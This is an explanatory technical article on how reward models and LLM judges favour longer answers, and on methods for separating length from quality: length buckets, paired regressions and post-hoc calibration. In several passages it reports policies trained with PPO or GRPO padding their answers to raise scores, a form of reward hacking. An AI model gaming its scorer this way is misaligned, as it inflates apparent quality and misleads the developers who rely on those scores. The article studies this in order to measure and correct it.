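# Separating answer length from answer quality in reward-model and LLM-judge scores

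## Why answer length gets mixed up with answer quality

Developers of language models need to know which of two answers to a prompt is better far more often than they could ask people, so they use automatic scorers. A reward model is a neural network trained on preference data, which records which answer somebody picked from a pair. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score an answer or pick the better of two. The language model that wrote the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. To compare two policies, developers often report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the scorer, or a person, prefers one policy's answer to the other's.

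Reward models and LLM judges often give longer answers higher scores. If a newly trained policy wins more comparisons than its predecessor and also writes answers twice as long, the gain could come from better content, the extra words, or both, and we can't tell which from the average score alone.

### How comparisons become scores, and scores become training

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that links comparisons to ratings. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

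$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity in the brackets is the reward difference, or reward delta: the score of one answer minus the score of another answer to the same prompt. A reward difference of 0 means a 50% chance of preference, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices people really made. The token difference is the matching quantity for length: the length of answer 1 minus the length of answer 2, in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

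The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N sampling, where N answers to a prompt are sampled and the one with the highest reward is kept. Developers can also train the policy to produce high-scoring answers. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy towards answers that scored higher than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the policy can learn any preference for longer answers among the people who labelled those pairs.

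PPO runs usually include a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), training maximises

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point: it gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

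That exponential can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for their final policies. If padding earns an answer 0.1 of extra reward, then at the optimum the odds of the padded answer over the plain one grow by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2$, or about 7.4. A real training run may not reach the optimum, but it pushes the policy in that direction.

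### Padding, content and prompts

Suppose a prompt asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. A short answer is "100 °C." A longer one is "Great question, and one that many people wonder about! At sea level, water boils at 100 °C, so if you are at sea level you can expect your water to boil at 100 °C." The longer answer adds no information, so a scorer that rates it higher has a verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers when the extra text has no value.

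Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the preference for longer answers by having a language model rewrite answers to 100 user questions to make them wordier without changing anything else. Their scorers picked the wordy version 60.1% of the time. This is decent evidence of a bias, though the rewriting changed more than wordiness in at least one case. In the sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the "verbose" version also mentions exercising for 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, which some readers would count as information. The bias also varies a lot between scorers. When Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, an older one favoured verbose answers and several newer ones gave them lower scores.

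Answers can also be longer because they contain more useful information. Suppose somebody asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure medicine. One answer is "Check with your pharmacist first." Another gives the same advice and adds that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, weaken the effect of several common blood pressure drugs, and harm the kidneys when taken with some of them. The longer answer deserves a higher score. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute most of the reward gains in two of their three settings to length, but they acknowledge that longer output may simply be more informative.

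An experiment in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how easily this legitimate effect can be mistaken for a bias. Six LLM judges graded answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Within a single question, the median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for every judge, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. Yet writers whose answers ran to about 520 characters scored no higher on average than those who wrote about 230 (0.868 versus 0.875). Within a question, longer answers tended to cover more of the rubric, and the judges rewarded that coverage.

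The last source of the pattern is differences between prompts. For example, a reward model might give 0.8 to the answer "Canberra" for the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and 2.9 to a 400-word itinerary for "Plan a three-day trip to Canberra with two children". Both answers are a sensible length. Over thousands of such prompts, a plot of score against length would slope upwards, even if length had no effect on how the model scored different answers to the same prompt.

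Bradley-Terry training uses only the score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. As *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out, the training therefore doesn't fix the general level of scores on each prompt. The paper estimates how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On the HelpSteer2 validation set, the between-prompt share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models, some trained on ratings and some on pairs, and about zero for human ratings of the same material. The paper doesn't measure how much of this variation is correlated with length, but with such large differences between prompts, length could easily look important.

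Fein and colleagues report a case where the correlation between score and length, pooled across prompts, is clearly misleading about padding. They describe the newer generation of models, which includes Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, as overcorrected, prone to prefer concise wrong answers to verbose right ones. Yet across the varied prompts of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, this model's scores still correlate with length at +0.267, compared with +0.611 for the older model. When they instead sampled 64 answers to each prompt and computed the correlation within prompts, the correlation's average magnitude over five reward models was only 0.10. The prompts and answers differed between the two measurements, so the whole drop can't be attributed to pooling.

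### The right correction depends on the cause

If the scorer rewards padding, the extra reward is an error, and an evaluator should remove it. If the extra words carry useful content, removing the reward creates an error, as when the ibuprofen answer loses points for its warning about the kidneys. If the pattern comes from differences between prompts, comparing answers to the same prompt is enough, without penalising length, because any constant that belongs to the prompt cancels out of the reward difference.

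When answers to different prompts have to compete, for instance for a place in a training set, subtracting each prompt's average score is a convenient way to seek the same protection. But it also removes real differences in quality, because some prompts attract better answers than others. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted prompt averages, estimated from separate reference answers, and then kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool, the human helpfulness rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

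Flat length penalties are blunter still, and they remain in use. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives one for HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers to medical questions against rubrics:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the original score as a fraction of 1 and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. On the benchmark's Professional version, $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$, so every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 2.94 points out of 100. The deduction on the Hard version is 7.84 points. KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters on the Hard version and lost about 16 points, while GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 1,700 and gained about 2. A penalty like this may be a reasonable way to discourage rambling, but it deducts as many points for a drug warning as for a repeated sentence of the same length.

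Meeting more of a rubric doesn't fully justify an answer's length, because longer answers contain more claims, and each one could be wrong. In a training run described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as they satisfied more of the rubric items that require something to be present. Performance on items that require something to be absent had essentially no relation to length. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests checking the accuracy of the added material as well as its quantity.

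### Confounder or mediator

In causal analysis, length can act as a confounder or a mediator. A confounder affects the outcome independently and is correlated with the supposed cause, so a careless comparison attributes the confounder's effect to the cause. (The strict textbook definition requires the confounder to influence both the cause and the outcome.) A mediator is changed by the cause and in turn changes the outcome.

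When an answer is padded, length is a confounder, because it raises the score independently of the content whose effect the evaluator wants to measure. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) treat length as a nuisance feature that may correlate with the real causes of human preference, for instance because annotators tend to prefer longer text. Length is instead a mediator when a policy learns to include more relevant facts, since the facts take more words and the reader benefits from those words. Holding length fixed then removes part of the improvement that the evaluator set out to measure. In the Canberra example, the confounder is the prompt, which determines both the length and the score, and length itself has no effect on the score.

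These labels depend on the question. If the question is how a round of training changed the score, length lies on the path from training to score, so in a strict causal diagram it would be a mediator even when all the extra words are padding. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as a mediator of several mechanisms at once and note that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features of an answer cause people to prefer it.

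*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of only +0.178 between response length and sycophancy score over 1,200 responses, but +0.548 among prompts where the user appeals to authority. Pooling different kinds of prompts can therefore hide a correlation as well as create one. The judges may have given longer responses higher sycophancy scores because of their length, or those responses may have contained more flattery, since praise takes words. In one category the correlation was negative, at −0.163, because the most sycophantic responses there were short and gushing. This counts against a pure length bias, but settling the question would require answers whose length the experimenters had fixed in advance.

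### The 2020 length check

This problem has existed for about as long as language models have been trained on human preferences at scale. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected human comparisons of summaries, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the models against it with PPO. They expected length to interfere, so they only kept posts whose original human-written summary had between 24 and 48 tokens. Labelers still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged to the longest length allowed, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

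To find out how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It predicted which summary the labeler would choose from the identity of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In effect,

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = a_A - a_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ stand for the strength of each policy and $\gamma$ for the pull of length. Two summaries of equal length have a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so dropping the last term gives the predicted preference at equal length. The length-controlled win rates of the AlpacaEval benchmark later relied on the same basic move.

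Controlling for length lowered the rate at which the largest policy's summaries were preferred to human-written ones from 70% to 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of that 6.7-billion-parameter policy's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. But because the regression has a single term for length, it also discounts votes that longer summaries won by conveying more of the post. If some of the extra length was useful in this way, the 65% figure understates the policy's quality.

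In a side experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers rated summaries of news articles on a 7-point scale. Summaries that copied the first three sentences of each article scored 6.23, against 5.54 for the reference summaries, but they were also about 50% longer. Using regression to adjust them to the references' length lowered their score to 5.68, which removes roughly four fifths of the lead. But Stiennon and colleagues attribute the lead partly to longer summaries covering more of the article, and the regression also removed the benefit of that extra coverage.

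They also found a length bias in the reward model itself. Labelers made small edits that improved summaries, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved versions higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred them. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people still preferred it 76.4% of the time.

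A follow-up, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), tried to control for length through its labeling instructions. The researchers told labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget and to choose the summary that made better use of its budget. Under these instructions, length had no significant effect on the quality ratings, and the researchers saw no need to correct for it afterwards.

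## Reward by length bucket: a 2023 study of PPO training

The 2020 regression assumed that a single coefficient on the logarithm of the length ratio captures how preference changes with length. Sorting answers by length avoids that assumption. An evaluator groups answers from before and after training into length buckets, such as 100 to 119 tokens, and compares the two average rewards in each bucket. If the trained model scores higher only because it writes more long answers, most of the gain should disappear within the buckets.

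Singhal and colleagues published this analysis in October 2023 and revised it for the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling. They worked with Llama-7B, a small model by the standards of the time, in versions already fine-tuned on example answers. For each of three datasets they trained a reward model, then used PPO to train the policy against it:

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to general questions, with human choices between them.
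- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies that a language model wrote. The "worse" replies came from prompts with added instructions such as a request to be unhelpful.

The researchers then sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset, with a cap of 256 tokens, and sorted them into 20-token buckets.

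### Non-length reward gain

Let $n_k$ be the number of answers in bucket $k$ and $\bar r_k$ their average reward. The non-length reward gain, or NRG, is a weighted sum of the gains inside the buckets:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_k w_k \left(\bar r_k^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{before}}\right), \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k^{\text{before}} + n_k^{\text{after}}}{\sum_j \left(n_j^{\text{before}} + n_j^{\text{after}}\right)}$$

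Dividing NRG by the total gain in average reward, $\Delta R$, gives the share of the gain that arose among answers of similar length. (The 2023 version of the paper has the same quantity under the name "weighted reward gain".)

Here is an invented example with two buckets and 500 answers from each model:

| Bucket | Answers before | Mean reward before | Answers after | Mean reward after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
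| Short | 400 | 0.20 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Long | 100 | 1.00 | 400 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| All | 500 | 0.36 | 500 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Each bucket holds half of the 1,000 answers, so the non-length reward gain (NRG) is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05, about 9% of the total gain of 0.53. The other 0.48 comes from the shift towards long answers, whose share rose by 60 percentage points. A long answer scores 0.80 more than a short one, so the shift adds 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48.

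Demographers have used this arithmetic since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa worked out how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their different age structures. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives the formula, which weights each group by the average of its shares in the two populations. When both models supply the same number of answers and every bucket contains answers from both, Kitagawa's within-group part equals NRG, and the remainder is exactly the effect of the shift in lengths. If a bucket contains answers from only one model, this no longer holds, and the remainder also includes any change in quality among those answers.

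### What the buckets showed

Singhal and colleagues report these results for standard PPO. The last row gives the ratio from a second run, in which they raised the penalty for moving away from the starting policy from 0.04 to 0.12.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| NRG | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
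| NRG as a share of the total | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Same share, stronger drift penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, the reward model scored the trained policy's answers barely higher than the starting policy's answers of the same length. On RLCD, about a quarter of the reward gain remained between answers of the same length. In the runs with the stronger penalty, making an answer 40 tokens longer often raised its reward more than PPO did at a fixed length.

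Singhal and colleagues offer two explanations for why Stack is the exception. The starting policy's answers were already close to the length cap, so PPO had little room to earn reward by lengthening them. Technical questions may also depend more on features other than length. The cap is probably only a partial explanation, because Stack answers still grew by 54 tokens on average, more than the RLCD answers did.

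The ratios are less precise than they look, because a separate table of average rewards in the paper gives different total gains. For WebGPT, the average reward rises from −0.45 before PPO to 0.25 after, a gain of 0.70 instead of 0.82, but this hardly matters because NRG is tiny compared with either total. The discrepancy matters a lot for Stack with the stronger penalty, where the average rewards imply a gain of only 0.25, which is smaller than the NRG of 0.37. The two tables may use different samples of answers, but the 56.5% ratio warrants caution either way.

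### Training on length alone

If PPO mostly taught the policy to write longer answers, a reward that ignores content should work nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks at 1 when the answer is $L$ tokens long and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. The study set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a simpler baseline, it sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

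| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the length-only policy and the standard one are effectively tied on all three datasets. This reflects badly on the reward models, because these judges rated a policy trained with a formula based only on length about as good as one trained on tens of thousands of preferences.

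The longest-of-eight baseline counts against the idea that the judges simply liked longer answers. On WebGPT, it produced longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but did no better than the starting policy. So training on length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect the drift penalty was responsible. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting policy, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy may have reached the target length by being more descriptive instead. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, where answers became much longer and won less often. But the baseline isn't a perfect control, since the longest of eight answers may be the longest because it rambles.

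Win rates against a weak common opponent can also hide differences between policies. In the 2023 version, the length-only policies won 48% of direct comparisons with standard PPO on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. Standard PPO was therefore clearly ahead on Stack, the dataset where NRG was largest, even though the two policies had nearly the same win rate against the starting model.

### Where the reward models' length preference came from

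Longer answers tended to score higher even when the prompt was the same. To check whether differences between prompts could explain the whole bucket pattern, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and reward within each set, and averaged over prompts. The average correlations were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

The preference data was much less skewed toward longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the recorded choice 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models agreed with it 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the time, so the gain over the length rule on WebGPT was less than six percentage points.

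To see how a slight preference for longer answers became a strong correlation with length, the researchers trained the reward models for five epochs and tracked how confidently they ranked each training pair. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so the models seem to have learned little from them. When the models were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, whether or not the labels agreed. This suggests that length was easy to learn from data in which most other patterns were hard to learn.

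An obvious remedy is to balance the data, by discarding pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one at each size of length difference. The results were very uneven:

- On WebGPT the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than a coin flip.
- On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.
- On Stack the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance. PPO with this reward model produced answers of 148 tokens on average, shorter than the starting policy's, and the simulated annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time.

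The Stack result is good evidence that technical answers gave the reward model something other than length to learn. It also shows that, in at least one setting, the improvement didn't require the extra length.

Changes to PPO were less successful than changes to the data. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward prevented training from making progress on WebGPT and Stack. Every PPO variant that did train still produced longer answers than the starting policy and earned less reward than standard PPO.

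These results cover only 2023 models with 7 billion parameters and open helpfulness datasets. The same researchers also trained a reward model for harmlessness, which had a within-prompt correlation of about −0.3 between length and reward, presumably because a brief refusal is usually harmless. PPO against that model didn't lengthen answers. Length bias has persisted, as Lamparth and colleagues note in their review of later work, but it can be milder. *PIKA* (2025) found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward over 5,000 prompts with five answers each.

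### Where length buckets mislead

The most serious problem for NRG is a lack of overlap between the two policies' answer lengths. When average length goes from 100 tokens to 230, the shared buckets contain the starting policy's unusually long answers and the trained policy's unusually short ones. Buckets with answers from only one policy have no gain to measure. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* describes the same problem in a study of schools, where researchers sorted schools into seven groups and dropped one because the comparison schools had no matches for it. Dropping the group was reasonable, but the result then applies only to the groups that remain.

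Singhal and colleagues saw little overlap on WebGPT and Stack, so they added runs with the stronger drift penalty. On WebGPT, this cut the average length to 120 tokens and made the comparison much fairer. The NRG was 0.03, almost the same as before, and its share of the total gain rose from 2.0% to 15.1% mainly because the total gain had shrunk to 0.20. On Stack, the stronger penalty barely helped, since answers still averaged 250 tokens. These runs also produced different policies, so they can't fully show what standard PPO did.

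Reward can still rise with length inside a wide bucket. Suppose reward rises by 0.01 per token and nothing else changes. In a bucket from 100 to 199 tokens, the old answers might average 130 tokens and the new ones 170, so the bucket would show a gain of 0.40 that is entirely due to length. Narrower buckets reduce this error but don't eliminate it. On WebGPT, total reward rose by 0.82 as answers grew by 130 tokens, or roughly 0.006 per token. At that rate, new answers that were three tokens longer than the old ones within the average bucket would explain the entire NRG of 0.02. The error usually inflates NRG when training makes answers longer, so the study probably understates the role of length on this point.

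Length caps create a similar problem in the top bucket. With a 256-token limit, the bucket groups answers that would have ended at 260 tokens with answers that would have run to 600, and some of them are cut off mid-sentence.

Narrower buckets contain fewer answers, which makes the estimate for each bucket noisier. A 256-token range contains 13 buckets of 20 tokens, so 500 answers come to about 38 per bucket, with far fewer at the edges. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2* warns that, in this kind of analysis generally, more subgroups mean smaller samples and more chance findings. If a bucket has 2 old answers and 150 new ones, and rewards within it have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of its gain is about 0.36. Because the weights count both models' answers together, that bucket would have 15% of the weight in NRG and would alone contribute a standard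 error of about 0.05, more than twice the WebGPT figure. The NRG values are published without confidence intervals, so it isn't clear that 0.02 differs from zero, or from 0.10.

No number of buckets is perfect. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* reports that five equal-sized groups can remove over 90% of the bias from a variable, but I don't expect that figure to hold for models whose answers hardly overlap in length.

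It also relays the advice to repeat the analysis with different numbers of buckets and to run a regression within each bucket to address the remaining bias. An NRG that changes greatly when the bucket width goes from 10 to 40 tokens is not very reliable.

The choice of weights didn't matter in the worked example, because both buckets gained 0.05. It would matter if short answers improved from 0.20 to 0.40 while long ones stayed at 1.00, for a total gain of 0.52. Weighting the buckets by the old model's lengths (80% short) gives a within-bucket gain of 0.16, or 31% of the total. The new model's lengths (20% short) give 0.04, or 8%, and the pooled weights in NRG give 0.10, or 19%. All three figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things. The old weights measure how much reward would have risen if the model had kept writing answers as long as before. The new weights measure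 how much higher the new answers score than old answers of the same length. Pooled weights are a compromise, and an evaluator who uses them should check whether the other two give a similar result.

A bucket can also hold answers to different prompts before and after training. For example, a test might have two prompts, one asking for a capital city and one asking for an explanation of vaccines. Before training, the capital-city answer scores 0.5 and the vaccine answer scores 1.5. Length has no effect on either score. Training improves both answers, adding 0.3 to each score, and lengthens the capital-city answer from 20 to 110 tokens and the vaccine answer from 110 to 200. Only the bucket from 100 to 119 tokens contains answers from both models. It held the vaccine answer at 1.5 and now holds the capital-city answer at 0.8, so NRG is −0.7 even though both answers improved.

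If we subtract the old model's average reward on each prompt from both models' scores, the bucket in this example shows the true gain of 0.3. We could also compare answers to the same prompt that have similar lengths, as the AdapAlpaca benchmark later did. A changing mix of prompts is unlikely to explain the WebGPT result, because the within-prompt correlations are high, but we can't tell from these correlations how much the changing mix distorted the NRG.

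One WebGPT question in the paper's sample answers asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a paragraph of explanation, some of it wrong. Correcting the answer improved it and needed only a few words. But the bucket method compares the new answer with the old model's long answers to other questions, not with the wrong answer it replaced, so the improvement can easily be counted in the share attributed to length.

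### What a bucket table should show

For each bucket, a table should give the number of answers from each model, both average rewards, and the gain with a 95% interval. It could also include average length, to show any length trend that remains within the bucket. Below the table, and before giving the ratio, the evaluator should state what share of each model's answers falls in buckets containing answers from both models, so that readers know if, for example, only a tenth of the new answers have a counterpart. To get the intervals, the evaluator can resample whole prompts, keeping the old and new answers to each prompt together, and recompute NRG each time.

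In the worked example, if rewards within each bucket have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the answers are independent, the 95% interval for NRG is about −0.03 to 0.13, or −5% to 24% of the total gain of 0.53. A sample of 1,000 answers is therefore too small to justify a figure as exact as "about 9%".

Some evaluators sort prompts instead of answers, which keeps the same prompts in each bucket. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) groups problems by how often a model trained with GRPO solves them, to find out which ones benefit from a new training method. If the same answers were used for sorting and comparison, problems on which the GRPO model had been unlucky would appear to improve even if the new method had no effect, because of regression to the mean. The paper avoids this by sorting with 16 answers per problem and comparing with another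 16. But sorting prompts doesn't hold length fixed. The model trained with the new method also wrote longer answers, and the paper acknowledges that separating the effect of length from that of the method would take a length-matched or longer-trained baseline.

Twenty-token buckets suit the short answers of 2023 but would be impractical for many current models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training raised the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. Covering answers up to that length would take well over a hundred buckets, most of them nearly empty. Buckets that widen in proportion to length, for example by 10% at each step, are a better fit.

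The table also has to state which tokens were counted. Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and that reasoning may not be included in the text that is scored. When Nvidia's developers trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on preferences, responses grew quickly, mostly in the reasoning, but the reward model scored only the final answer. Here, buckets based on total tokens would sort the answers largely by text that had no direct influence on their scores.

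## Reward difference against token difference: correcting reward models for length

Length buckets can end up comparing an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. Working with pairs of answers to the same prompt avoids this. For each prompt $i$, an evaluator takes the new model's answer and the old model's answer, computes the reward difference $\Delta r_i$ and the token difference $\Delta \ell_i$ (new minus old in both cases), and fits a straight line:

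$$\Delta r_i = a + b\,\Delta \ell_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The slope $b$ is the extra reward associated with each extra token. The intercept $a$ is the predicted gain when the two answers have the same length, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the actual gain on prompt $i$ minus the gain the line predicts. Suppose the fit gives $b = 0.004$ and $a = 0.10$, and the new answers are 100 tokens longer on average. The average gain is then 0.10 + 0.004 × 100 = 0.50. Of this, 0.40 is associated with the extra length, and 0.10 would remain at equal length.

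The order of subtraction matters because if the evaluator picked it at random for each prompt, gains and losses would cancel, and $a$ would be near zero however much better the new model was. The regression can also test a reward model on its own. If both answers come from the same policy, there is no improvement to detect, and $b$ measures how much the reward rises with length within a typical prompt.

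### What the slope and the intercept absorb

The 0.40 may include more than the reward for padding, because the regression uses only token counts and can't separate padding from useful content. Suppose each extra token adds 0.001 to the reward whatever it contains, and every 50 extra tokens include one more relevant fact, which adds another 0.15. The facts add 0.15 / 50 = 0.003 per token, so the fitted slope is still 0.001 + 0.003 = 0.004. But only 0.10 of the gain comes from padding. The real improvement is 0.40, and the intercept of 0.10 understates it by three quarters.

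Varying answer length on purpose doesn't isolate its effect on scores, because a model asked for more detail may add findings as well as words. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from 505.5 to 1,904.5 characters, and both models' scores rose with length. The researchers then used the slope of score against length to adjust the scores of ten models. The paper acknowledges that this slope reflects both added words and added findings, so it treats the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how far the results depend on length, and not as scores free of length's influence.

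The error can also go the other way. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes write more when they are uncertain, and that these longer answers are less accurate. If the longest new answers are long because the model was uncertain, their poor content lowers the slope. The regression then underestimates the reward for padding, and $a$ overstates the improvement.

A curved relation causes a different problem. Suppose the old answers are all 60 tokens long, and reward rises by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and then stops rising. The new answers are no better, but they are 100, 140, 180 or 220 tokens long. Each gains 0.40, so the fitted line is flat, with $b = 0$ and $a = 0.40$. The regression attributes the whole gain to quality, although all of it came from length.

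This mistake is possible because no pair in the example has a token difference below 40, so the value at zero is pure extrapolation. Even if the relation really is a straight line, a shortage of pairs near zero makes $a$ imprecise. With $n$ pairs, residuals of standard deviation $s$, and token differences with mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$, its standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}(a) \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{1 + \frac{m^2}{d^2}}$$

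With 500 pairs, $s = 0.5$, $m = 100$ and $d = 40$, the standard error is 0.06, compared with 0.02 if the two models wrote equally long answers on average. The 95% interval for the intercept of 0.10 is then about −0.02 to 0.22. If the token differences are normally distributed, only about 3 of the 500 new answers are as short as the old ones or shorter, so there is hardly any data to check the line near a token difference of zero, where the intercept is estimated. Before trusting $a$, an evaluator should plot the pairs and refit the line on those with the smallest token differences to see if the intercept moves.

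### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

Researchers who study a reward model, as opposed to a newly trained policy, usually report a correlation between reward and length, either pooled over all prompts or averaged within prompts. The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Shorter answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Convert 5 miles to kilometres | 10 tokens, reward 1.0 | 40 tokens, reward 0.7 |
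| Explain why the sky is blue | 110 tokens, reward 2.0 | 140 tokens, reward 1.7 |
| Draft a cover letter | 310 tokens, reward 3.0 | 340 tokens, reward 2.7 |

The longer answer gets a reward 0.3 lower on every prompt, so the within-prompt correlation between length and reward is −1. The pooled correlation is +0.94 because the prompts that need long answers happen to get high rewards.

Best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation is of very little use for predicting which answers it will select. Subtracting each prompt's average reward from the rewards in the table would change the pooled correlation from +0.94 to −0.12 without changing any choice between answers.

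A length correction based on the pooled trend can make the scores worse here, because the reward model already favors the shorter answer in each pair. The best straight line through all six points rises by about 0.006 per token. Subtracting it lowers the longer answer's score by another 0.19 relative to the shorter one's, so the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.49.

Some papers give enough detail to check both kinds of relation. *PIKA* reports its correlation of 0.31 over all prompts, but also reports that the reward model chose the longest of the five candidates on 30.8% of prompts. We would expect 20% if its choices were unrelated to length. That is a fairly mild preference, and some of it may be because the longer answers were better.

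### Subtracting the average reward at each length

The best-known method for correcting scores after the fact comes from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. It needs no retraining and no new human labels, only a collection of answers that the reward model has already scored. The method assumes that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. If $\hat r(\ell)$ is the typical reward of answers of length $\ell$, the corrected reward difference between two answers is

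$$\Delta r^{\text{corrected}} = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - \big(\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big)$$

The simpler of Huang and colleagues' two ways to estimate $\hat r(\ell)$ is a local average, the mean reward of all answers whose length is close to $\ell$. Suppose a 900-character answer scores 2.4 and a 500-character answer scores 2.0, a difference of 0.4. If answers of around 900 characters average 1.9 and answers of around 500 average 1.2, length alone predicts a difference of 0.7. The corrected difference is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, which favours the shorter answer. Huang and colleagues count an answer as close if its length is within a quarter of the average length gap between paired answers, and they don't correct a pair if there are fewer than ten neighbours.

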